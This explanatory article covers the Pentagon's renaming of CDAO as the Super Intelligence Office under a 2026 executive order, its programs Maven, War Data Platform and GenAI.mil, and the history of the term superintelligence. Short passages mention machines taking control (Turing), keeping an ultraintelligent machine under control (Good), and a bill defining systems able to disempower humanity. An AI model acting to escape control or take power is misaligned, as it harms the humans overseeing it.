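# The Pentagon's "Super Intelligence Office" and the established meaning of superintelligence

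## Which office was renamed, and what does it do?

The Super Intelligence Office (SIO) is the part of the US Department of Defense that supplies the armed forces with data and artificial intelligence (AI) software. It was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until 13 November 2026. The change follows a September 2026 executive order in which President Donald Trump told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers and AI companies already used the word "superintelligence", usually to mean hypothetical future systems that surpass human-level general intelligence, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The office works on more familiar technology: a command system for finding and striking targets, a platform for the department's data, and a portal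 to commercial chatbots.

The Pentagon announced the change under the name Department of War, which the administration prefers, though formally renaming the department requires an act of Congress. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported the change on 13 November, and Soldier Systems Daily reprinted the full text five days later. The office also got a new logo, new LinkedIn and X accounts, and a new web address, SI.mil, which replaces AI.mil. The new site has the office's public resources and its portals for companies that want to sell to the Pentagon or work with it. It now lists only two staff members.

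Cameron Stanley, one of the two, runs the office. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services and had earlier been chief data officer for the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security, according to CDAO's *Leadership* page. In the announcement, Stanley called the redesignation "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and said the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". The office's mission would be to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority" in every domain, though the Pentagon did not define "sovereign".

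According to the announcement, the office's programs, open calls for industry proposals and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". The new name would be phased in across the department's digital systems and the headquarters of its components over the following weeks. The announcement included no new program, no budget and no change in whom the office reports to.

### How the office came about

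The office's main forerunner was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon set up in June 2018 to move AI from development into operational use. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a background paper for Congress, traces what followed. The center sat under the department's chief information officer and coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. Its early assignments had little to do with combat and included predictive maintenance, humanitarian aid and troop health.

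In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the creation of CDAO as the center's successor, and the new office reached full operating capability in 2022. CDAO's *Organization* page, which predates the renaming, names four bodies that came together in it:

- JAIC itself
- the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists
- the chief data officer, who is responsible for making common data sets available across the department
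- Advana, a data analytics program from the comptroller's office

The merger was incomplete. Hicks aligned the chief data officer's work with the new office, but that officer still reported through the chief information officer, as the law required. DefenseScoop also counts the Maven program among the merged bodies, although CDAO at first received only part of it.

CDAO's head at first reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. Hicks later said that the aim had been an "empowered" office. On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, who had succeeded Hicks as deputy secretary, moved CDAO down a level. It now reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In its statement on the move, CDAO (2025) promised faster adoption of AI across the department and cited the White House's AI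 Action Plan.

The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force lieutenant general who was JAIC's first director, thought the Pentagon's intentions hardly mattered once the office no longer reported to the deputy secretary: "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had previously reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that the arrangement "impeded its influence". Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary.

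Defenders of the move answered that it would bring research, engineering and deployment together. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it would "not create additional review layers or bureaucratic processes". Andrew Mapes, Stanley's deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office no longer had to maintain its own business staff and could concentrate on delivering software. He also said that the move had, if anything, made AI more prominent.

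It was a step down on the organization chart, but the office's workload has since grown. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganized the Pentagon's technology bodies again. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes a single group under the chief technology officer that includes CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit and the research agency DARPA. Mike Groen, who succeeded Shanahan at JAIC, told Breaking Defense (2026) that he looked forward to the day "we stop writing org charts and start writing code".

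Hegseth's AI strategy, released the same month, gave CDAO seven "pace-setting projects" to lead. They include teamwork between drones and humans (Swarm Forge), AI agents for command systems (Agent Network), simulation (Ender's Foundry) and automated office work (Enterprise Agents). An agent here is a program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. Two months later, Feinberg gave the office full oversight of Maven Smart System, its best-known program.

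### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is command software. It puts information from many sensors and databases on one map and lets an officer go from spotting a target to ordering a strike without leaving the program. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The software came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place.

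A user sees live satellite or drone feeds. Computer-vision models, which are programs that recognize objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts check these labels. The user can select a target and see which aircraft or other weapons are near enough to strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. An algorithm ranks the options. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds.

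The "AI" in Maven is several kinds of software joined together, and much of the benefit comes from combining them. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

The system later gained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which let users question it in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude had done this work up to the time of the CSIS account in 2026. By then, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on Claude's use. The label required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and Anthropic was challenging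 it in court.

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command has Maven, and that by Stanley's count it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Maven had a little over 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It has probably risen since, because the Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon is also extending the software from intelligence and operations to logistics, supply and budgets.

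CSIS cites an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, though this compares an exercise with a real campaign. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to what Stanley told GovCIO, 13,000 over 38 days. These figures measure speed and volume, but not how often the system's detections were right.

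DefenseScoop (2026) reports that in a memo of 9 March 2026, Feinberg wanted to make Maven permanent by turning it into a "program of record", an approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. He also asked Michael to study moving Maven permanently to a possible new program office for joint command and control. For the 2027 fiscal year, the department asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

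### The War Data Platform

The War Data Platform, the least visible of the three programs, is the renamed and reorganized Advana. Advana began as a tool for the Pentagon's comptroller and gathered so many users and applications that Federal News Network called it a "victim of its own success". The Pentagon has since split it into three parts and narrowed its purpose. Before the renaming, CDAO described the platform as a core layer that gives developers standardized access to data from across the department so they can build AI agents and other applications.

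The platform's direct users are therefore mostly people who build or run other software. Most staff would use it indirectly, through an application that draws on its data. One such application was GAMECHANGER, a search tool for the department's policy documents, which ran on the platform until CDAO (2026) announced its transfer to GenAI.mil in June.

Newsroom America reports that auditors gave a clean opinion on the platform's financial controls in September 2026, a step toward the Pentagon's goal of passing a full audit by 2028. Mapes has argued that none of the office's AI tools will succeed unless the department gets "our own data house in order".

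### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a website where Pentagon staff can use commercial chatbots in a secure government setting. CDAO launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The office adds a secure environment to the companies' own models. The Pentagon has cleared this environment for sensitive but unclassified information, and officials plan to bring such models to the secret and top secret networks as well.

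People use it for paperwork and other back-office tasks, much as office workers elsewhere use chatbots. They can also build agents on it, and had built 100,000 by April 2026 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). When Trump's second term began, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI of any kind, mostly models the military had developed itself.

Officials have given different figures for how many people use the portal. On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher number for a single week than Mazol had given in total. One of the figures may have been out of date, or the two officials may have counted different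 things. Even by the lower figure, more than half the workforce had tried the portal. At the same conference, Stanley was worried about a shortage of computing power and wanted models of the right size for each job.

### The mission before and after

The office's description of itself changed along with its name.

| | Before 13 November 2026 | Since 13 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Speeding up the adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield" | "putting SI tools in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale" |
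| Aim | "decision advantage" | An "SI-First" military |
| Programs | Maven Smart System, War Data Platform, GenAI.mil | Existing programs continue |
| Head | Cameron Stanley | Cameron Stanley |
| Place in the Pentagon | Under the research and engineering under secretary | No change announced |

Some of this wording is simple substitution, such as "SI-First" for "AI-first." The Pentagon had talked of becoming "AI-first" since at least August 2025, and Stanley was still using the phrase in 2026. Soldiers and speed were also prominent in the earlier text.

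Other differences are harder to interpret. The old mission covered both giving troops the best digital tools and, under the heading "Beating bureaucracy", the department's business functions. The new description covers only the first. It also drops the words "data" and "analytics", and it mentions Maven and the War Data Platform but not GenAI.mil, the program that most Pentagon staff are likely to know. These changes could mean that the Pentagon now sees the office's role as narrower and more military. But the new description is a short paragraph at the end of a press release, while the old one filled a web page, and the Pentagon did not announce an end to the office's business work.

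## Why did the name change, and what did the president's order require?

Trump ordered federal agencies to use a new name for AI ten days after asking his followers for one. On 19 September 2026, he polled them online on three candidates: superior, extreme and supreme intelligence. He proposed "super intelligence", which was not in the poll, a few days later in his speech to the UN General Assembly, where he argued that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

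Then he held a second poll on Truth Social, his social network, this time between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order mentions no other consultation. The poll is a weak measure of public opinion because most of the voters were probably Trump's own followers, he had already told the UN which name he liked, and voters could not choose to keep the old name.

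Trump signed the order on Tuesday 29 September. A few hours earlier, he hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Technology executives also signed an accord that day, which Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, treats as separate from the order. The two are easy to confuse because Trump posted two pages under the order's title on Truth Social, and by Stanciuc's account the second page had six executives' signatures next to his own, including those of Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. An executive order needs only the president's signature, so the executives' signatures add nothing to its legal force.

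The White House argued that the name "artificial intelligence", which the computer scientist John McCarthy used in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, no longer fit the technology. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the change as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The lunch on AI risks is consistent with Politico's account but does not prove it, and Trump may well have had both reasons.

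### The order, clause by clause

Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, identifies the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) as Executive Order 14434. That number fits the sequence in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which lists *Emergency Tax Relief on Diesel Fuel* (2026) as Executive Order 14435.

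The order opens by giving its reasons, which concern "today's frontier systems", meaning the most capable AI models. The White House says these systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". This opening has no legal effect of its own. It matters mainly because it concerns only the most advanced systems, while the instructions that follow apply to every kind of AI.

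The main instruction is to executive departments and agencies. They are to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they would have written "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists the material that has to switch:

- official correspondence
- public communications
- websites
- reports
- policy documents
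- other nonstatutory documents, meaning anything that is not itself a law

The last item makes the list very broad. Stanciuc adds that the government must no longer recognize the old term where the rule applies.

Another clause lets agencies leave existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants and technical or historical documents as they are, so the change applies to new documents. A contract from August 2026 for "AI services" can keep its wording, but an agency writing a call for bids in November will probably ask for "SI services". Wiley Rein expected the new term to appear in procurement papers and agency guidance, and noted on 2 October that the switch had begun. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, had already posted a notice that it was updating its communications.

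The Energy Department read the order the same way. In guidance of 14 October, it told staff that the order applied to its official materials and that they did not have to update anything already published, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026).

These requirements apply only "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Many presidential orders include phrases like this, but here it has a practical effect, because Congress has used the words "artificial intelligence" in the names of public bodies. One of them, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, has its own section in the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes. An agency can presumably write about the committee's work on "SI", but it cannot change the committee's legal name. Stanciuc took the phrase as an admission that the order might not reach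 very far. That is true of the law, but the order covers nearly all of agencies' other writing, which is most of what they produce from day to day.

### A new term with the old definition

The order defines super intelligence as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, without adding a new description of the technology (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

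15 U.S.C. § 9401 defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that works toward objectives set by people and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. Under the statute, such systems use input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to work out options for information or action.

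The definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress enacted the Act on 1 January 2021 as one division of a much larger law, according to the statutory notes reproduced on CustomsMobile. That was almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

Under the order's wording, a system counts as super intelligence based on its type, however well or badly it performs. Maven's computer-vision models qualify, since each box they draw around a possible target is a prediction about what the image shows. A simple program that predicts when a truck will need a new part would also qualify.

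The two terms therefore cover exactly the same systems. To find out whether a program is super intelligence, an agency's lawyer has to check whether it is artificial intelligence under section 9401(3). As Dickey puts it, the immediate change is "linguistic", and US law on AI stays as it was.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar defines superintelligence by ability instead. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines "artificial superintelligence" as an AI system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Both tests require someone to measure what a system can do before deciding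 what to call it, and the truck-maintenance program would meet neither.

### Why the order cannot change the law

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes an executive order as a directive from the president telling officials in the executive branch to take or stop some action on policy or management. The president can tell these officials which words to use in their letters because they work under him. But changing a term in an existing statute takes the same steps the Constitution requires to pass a law. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, and then either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override his veto. If a president could redefine the words of a law by order, he could widen or narrow that law without a vote in Congress.

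If a statute requires an agency to report each year on its use of artificial intelligence, the order would have the agency put "Super Intelligence" on the cover. The agency would still have to report on the same systems as before, and a court reviewing its compliance would apply the definition that Congress wrote. Wiley Rein likewise concludes that federal terminology changes, but the range of technologies under federal law stays the same "unless and until" Congress amends the statutes.

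Reusing the existing definition of AI also avoided legal problems. If Trump had reserved the new term for the most capable systems, agencies would have needed a rule to distinguish them from ordinary AI, and their documents would no longer have matched the statutes they carry out. Because both terms have the same definition, a reader can replace every "SI" in a federal document with "AI" without changing its meaning.

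The order does not bind anyone outside the executive branch. On 30 September, a day after Trump signed it, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an order under which state agencies keep using "artificial intelligence". Companies and newspapers can keep using it too. On 27 October Trump pledged on Truth Social to remove the old term from relevant documents "and everything else", and urged *The Wall Street Journal* to adopt "SI". EconoTimes points out that he gave no date beyond "in short order" and did not explain how anyone would enforce the change. He has no evident power to impose the term on a private newspaper, and the First Amendment would be an obstacle if he tried.

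### The definition that Michael Kratsios was to propose

Trump did want the law to change eventually. His order gave Michael Kratsios, the assistant to the president for science and technology, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit draft legislation. Kratsios was to consult the heads of other agencies as appropriate and cover a federal definition of super intelligence, possible changes to references to AI in current statutes, and any further steps the president should take to establish the term in the executive branch.

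The middle item is the largest. Wiley Rein expected the changes to affect the 2020 act that contains the definition, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorize AI standards work and federal research on AI. Kratsios also had to decide whether "super intelligence" should mean anything that "artificial intelligence" does not, because the order did not specify this. If he kept the present definition and changed only the term, the amendments would be numerous but would have little effect. He could instead set a threshold of ability, which would fit the order's opening remarks about frontier systems much better. But then much of the software that agencies have called SI since September would no longer qualify, and the law would still need a word for it.

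Wiley Rein looked for clues in a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He warned governments against new international bodies that could hold back innovation, and described American work on model testing, cybersecurity and harmful uses of the technology. The firm thought these points would likely form the basis of any new definition. But they are a poor guide to one, because they concern how governments should treat the technology and don't specify which systems it includes.

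No published proposal was known as of 6 December 2026, eight days after the deadline. On that date Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the government's meaning of the term. This is weak evidence that no draft exists, because neither Wiley Rein nor Dickey mentions a duty to publish it, and Kratsios may have delivered it privately to the White House or to members of Congress. He may also have missed the deadline, as officials often do with executive orders.

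A draft would have no force until Congress passed it, and at least one member expects Congress to refuse. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on X in early December that from next year Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI". He made an exception for a frontier language model that had reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or come close to it. He was defining the term by ability, which is much closer to the older use of the word than to the order's.

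### From the order to the office

Within days, Trump used the term in the name of a new group. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence would lead the group, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Existing departments had to convert what they already had, and each wrote its own instructions for doing so.

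The State Department went further than the order's list. *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that applied the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The order's list covers the first three as correspondence, public communications and websites. Official titles have no obvious counterpart there, so the department seems to have added them on its own initiative.

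In the week of 23 October, the Navy became "one of the first services" to make the new term mandatory, according to *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026). The Marine Corps, which is part of the Department of the Navy, also switched. The order already applied to the services because they are part of an executive department, but sailors and Marines take instructions from their service, not from an executive order. The Pentagon's AI office made the switch on 13 November, 45 days after Trump signed the order. By 18 November, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) described the term as the federal government's own, though some experts called it more aspirational than accurate.

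Vincent's headline in DefenseScoop called the change a "Trump-ordered rebrand", and there is some basis for that description. The order covers letters, web pages and reports, all of which carry an office's name. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office could hardly sign a letter without using the words that Trump had told agencies to drop. Its web address, AI.mil, had the same problem.

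But the order lists kinds of documents, not offices, and the only deadline that Wiley Rein, Dickey and EconoTimes report is the one for Kratsios. When the Energy Department announced new research awards "to advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", Giella found that half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names. The comparison is loose because these are research projects rather than government offices, but it shows that an agency could adopt the new term in its own prose and keep older names.

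The new name is the best evidence that the Pentagon made a decision of its own. Replacing only "Artificial" with "Super" would have produced the "Chief Digital and Super Intelligence Office". The Pentagon also dropped "Chief Digital and", which the order did not require, and so put the new term at the center of the office's identity. Stanley's phrase "clear signal" is also typical of how officials describe their own decisions.

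The Pentagon could probably rename the office without asking Congress, since Hicks had created it by order and the department can generally rename offices it creates that way. The new name doesn't change any law that uses the old one.

The order made the old name awkward to keep, and the Pentagon most likely chose the new one itself. The White House may have privately told it to make the change, which would alter that judgment. Even without such an instruction, officials had good reason to go further than the order required, because Trump has called people who still use the term artificial intelligence "the enemy".

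## What did "superintelligence" mean before the renaming?

*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), an explainer for Defense One, called Trump's chosen term "an existing term of art". Researchers had been writing about "superintelligence" for nearly three decades, though the idea is older and the word predates computers.

*A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026), an article on the technology site Gizmodo, cites two dictionaries for 19th-century uses of "superintelligence", when the word meant something like God's will or an unknowable force controlling the universe. The article is a polemic against the renaming and covers this history in a single sentence, so it is only a rough guide. The religious and modern senses both place an intelligence above humanity, but the modern one adds that people might build it.

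In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted at the start of a public lecture by Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He added that even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species should feel greatly humbled. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, includes a bleaker remark from the same year, in which Turing said that machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

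### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, turned these remarks into an argument. Muehlhauser traces a first version to 1959. The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine", not "superintelligence", and meant by it a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

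Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good left one step of this argument to the reader. A machine that designs better than people can't necessarily design something better than itself. But people would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it would be the best they had managed to make, so a better designer with similar resources could presumably improve on it. The improved machine would be a better designer still, and so on.

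How fast this would go depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns would take less than four years in total. If each took longer than the last because the easy improvements had run out, progress would slow. Good's definition does not settle which would happen.

Sixty years later the question is still open. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), discusses "hyperbolic" growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Mathematically, such growth reaches infinity in a finite time. In natural systems, according to the report, frictions usually bring the rate down long before that, and the curve ends up S-shaped. The report adds that nobody knows where these frictions would begin for AI research done by AI. So "unquestionably" was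 too strong, though researchers still take the possibility of an explosion seriously.

Good's argument also doesn't require a machine that meets his full definition. A machine that surpassed people only at designing AI could start the same process, so an explosion could begin with a system that was not yet superintelligent. A superintelligence could also arrive slowly, without an explosion. These possibilities are a reason to keep the definition separate from the forecast.

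Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His guess that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks much better, since today's leading AI models are built from artificial neural networks.

Good also wanted the machine built. His paper's abstract begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He called it the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* includes this condition when quoting the sentence, but a web page that collects quotes from Good's paper stops just before it, so its readers see the promise without the warning.

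### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its standard meaning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and gave scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as examples. His 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* made the term common in Silicon Valley. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, notes from an online group that read the book, quotes its shorter definition: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

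The later version drops the three examples and compares the machine with "humans" instead of "the best human brains". Read literally, this sets a lower standard, since it is easier to exceed people in general than the best of them. Bostrom probably did not intend that, because the rest of the book is about minds that no human could rival.

Bostrom did not put a number on "greatly exceeds." In *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a machine "weakly superhuman" in a field if it beats every human most of the time, and "strongly superhuman" if it is better than all of them by a significant margin. Superintelligence requires the strong kind. A program that won 55 games out of 100 against the world's best player would be only weakly superhuman.

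On some tasks, even a superintelligence couldn't outperform a careful human. Tic-tac-toe, for example, always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Yudkowsky therefore also counts performance that is "optimal", meaning impossible to improve on.

The phrase **"virtually all domains"** excludes most of the candidates that people propose. A system could be the best mathematician in history and still fail the definition if it were poor at negotiating, judging character or planning a project. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom wrote in 1998 that they are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and are much worse than one human brain at many things. For example, one cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

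The word "cognitive" narrows the definition slightly by excluding physical abilities. A superintelligence need not be able to lift objects, though it would presumably be very good at designing robots that can.

The 1998 paper does not specify what a superintelligence must be physically made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue", brain tissue grown in a laboratory. In *FAQ*, a mailing-list post from August of that year, Bostrom (1998) added a human brain with extra circuitry. By 2014 he was considering five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, copying a human brain into software, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organizations.

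Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would not have to be artificial. A person with a sufficiently enhanced brain would qualify, but would not be AI under any ordinary definition. Nearly all the software that people call AI, from spam filters to route planners, is nowhere near superintelligent. The September order nevertheless makes "AI" and "superintelligence" synonyms.

Bostrom also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. The definition concerns performance, so a machine with no inner experience could meet it.

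The definition also doesn't specify what the machine would want. In the 2014 book, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent system whose only aim is to make as many paper clips as possible. The 1998 definition did include "general wisdom" among its examples, but a system could be good at working out what is wise without caring about the answer. Much of the later debate about danger depends on this distinction, which people often overlook when they assume that a much smarter being would also be wiser and kinder.

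### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The book describes three ways in which a mind could be "super". *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarizes the chapter.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, reproduces Bostrom's passage about this. At 10,000 times normal speed, the emulation could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since four years of work would take about three and a half hours. At a million times normal speed, it could do a thousand years of thinking in one working day. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. A teacup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which would feel like more than an hour at 10,000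 times normal speed.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general fields, is vastly better than that of any current thinking system. For example, ten million copies of a good engineer might qualify if they were coordinated well enough to design a new aircraft in a week, even though no single copy would be a genius. The collective form works best on problems with parts that can be solved in parallel.

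This category seems to conflict with what Bostrom wrote in 1998, when he excluded companies and the scientific community. The two positions are compatible if today's organizations are too slow and badly connected to count as superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The company can respond no faster than the employee who happens to be standing there, and any intelligence the organization adds comes from procedures it wrote months earlier.

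One participant in the group's discussion doubted that adding minds helps much. He estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much, which would mean that thousands of times more scientists produced roughly the same number of major discoveries. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. His count was informal and depends heavily on what one regards as a major advance, but it raises a real problem for anyone who expects many ordinary minds together to match an extraordinary one.

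A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however many of them try and however long they take. Bostrom explained it by comparing humans with other animals. A million chimpanzees with a million years would not produce a proof in calculus, because greater speed or numbers would not make up for the mental abilities they lack. A quality superintelligence would differ from us in a similar way. This form is the hardest to illustrate, because anyone who could describe such a mind's thoughts in detail could already think them.

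The forms overlap. The reading group's notes suggest that a fast enough mind could do anything a comparable collective could, since it could work through the parts of a task one after another and would lose less time to communication. Bostrom thought each form could eventually build the others. A speed superintelligence, for instance, would have many subjective centuries to invent a better kind of mind.

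### Chess engines, AGI and the "Levels of AGI" grid

Machines have beaten people at particular intellectual tasks for decades. Stockfish, a chess program, plays far better than any grandmaster but can do nothing else, not even play checkers. It is not superintelligent by Bostrom's standard, because it "greatly exceeds" human performance in only one domain rather than in "virtually all domains."

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies between such programs and superintelligence. It means roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at about human level, but definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher standard, requiring systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The term first appeared in a 1997 article on military technology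 by the physicist Mark Gubrud, whose definition included usefulness in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations".

The best-known attempt to put all of this on one chart comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually known as "Levels of AGI", sorts systems by performance and generality. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who can write English. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

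| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | Crowdwork services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | "Competent AGI" |
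| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | "Expert AGI" |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | "Exceptional AGI" |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | "Artificial Superintelligence" |

In 2023 Morris and colleagues marked every general level from 2 upward as "not yet achieved". The 2023 models in the table are long out of date, but the grid's structure does not depend on them.

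A system can reach the highest level in the narrow column without making any progress in the general one. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, outperforms the world's top scientists at that task, so it counts as "Superhuman Narrow AI". Superintelligence is the bottom right-hand cell, where a system is better than every human at a wide range of tasks. According to the paper, such a system would probably also have skills that people lack, perhaps decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. This idea is close to Bostrom's quality superintelligence.

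Most levels in the general column are kinds of AGI. Morris and colleagues think level 2, "Competent AGI", matches most earlier ideas of AGI. A system at that level must do as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and might do much better on some. They think OpenAI's definition belongs at level 4. So two people who both say "AGI" may mean systems two levels apart, and one of them may mean a system just one level below superintelligence.

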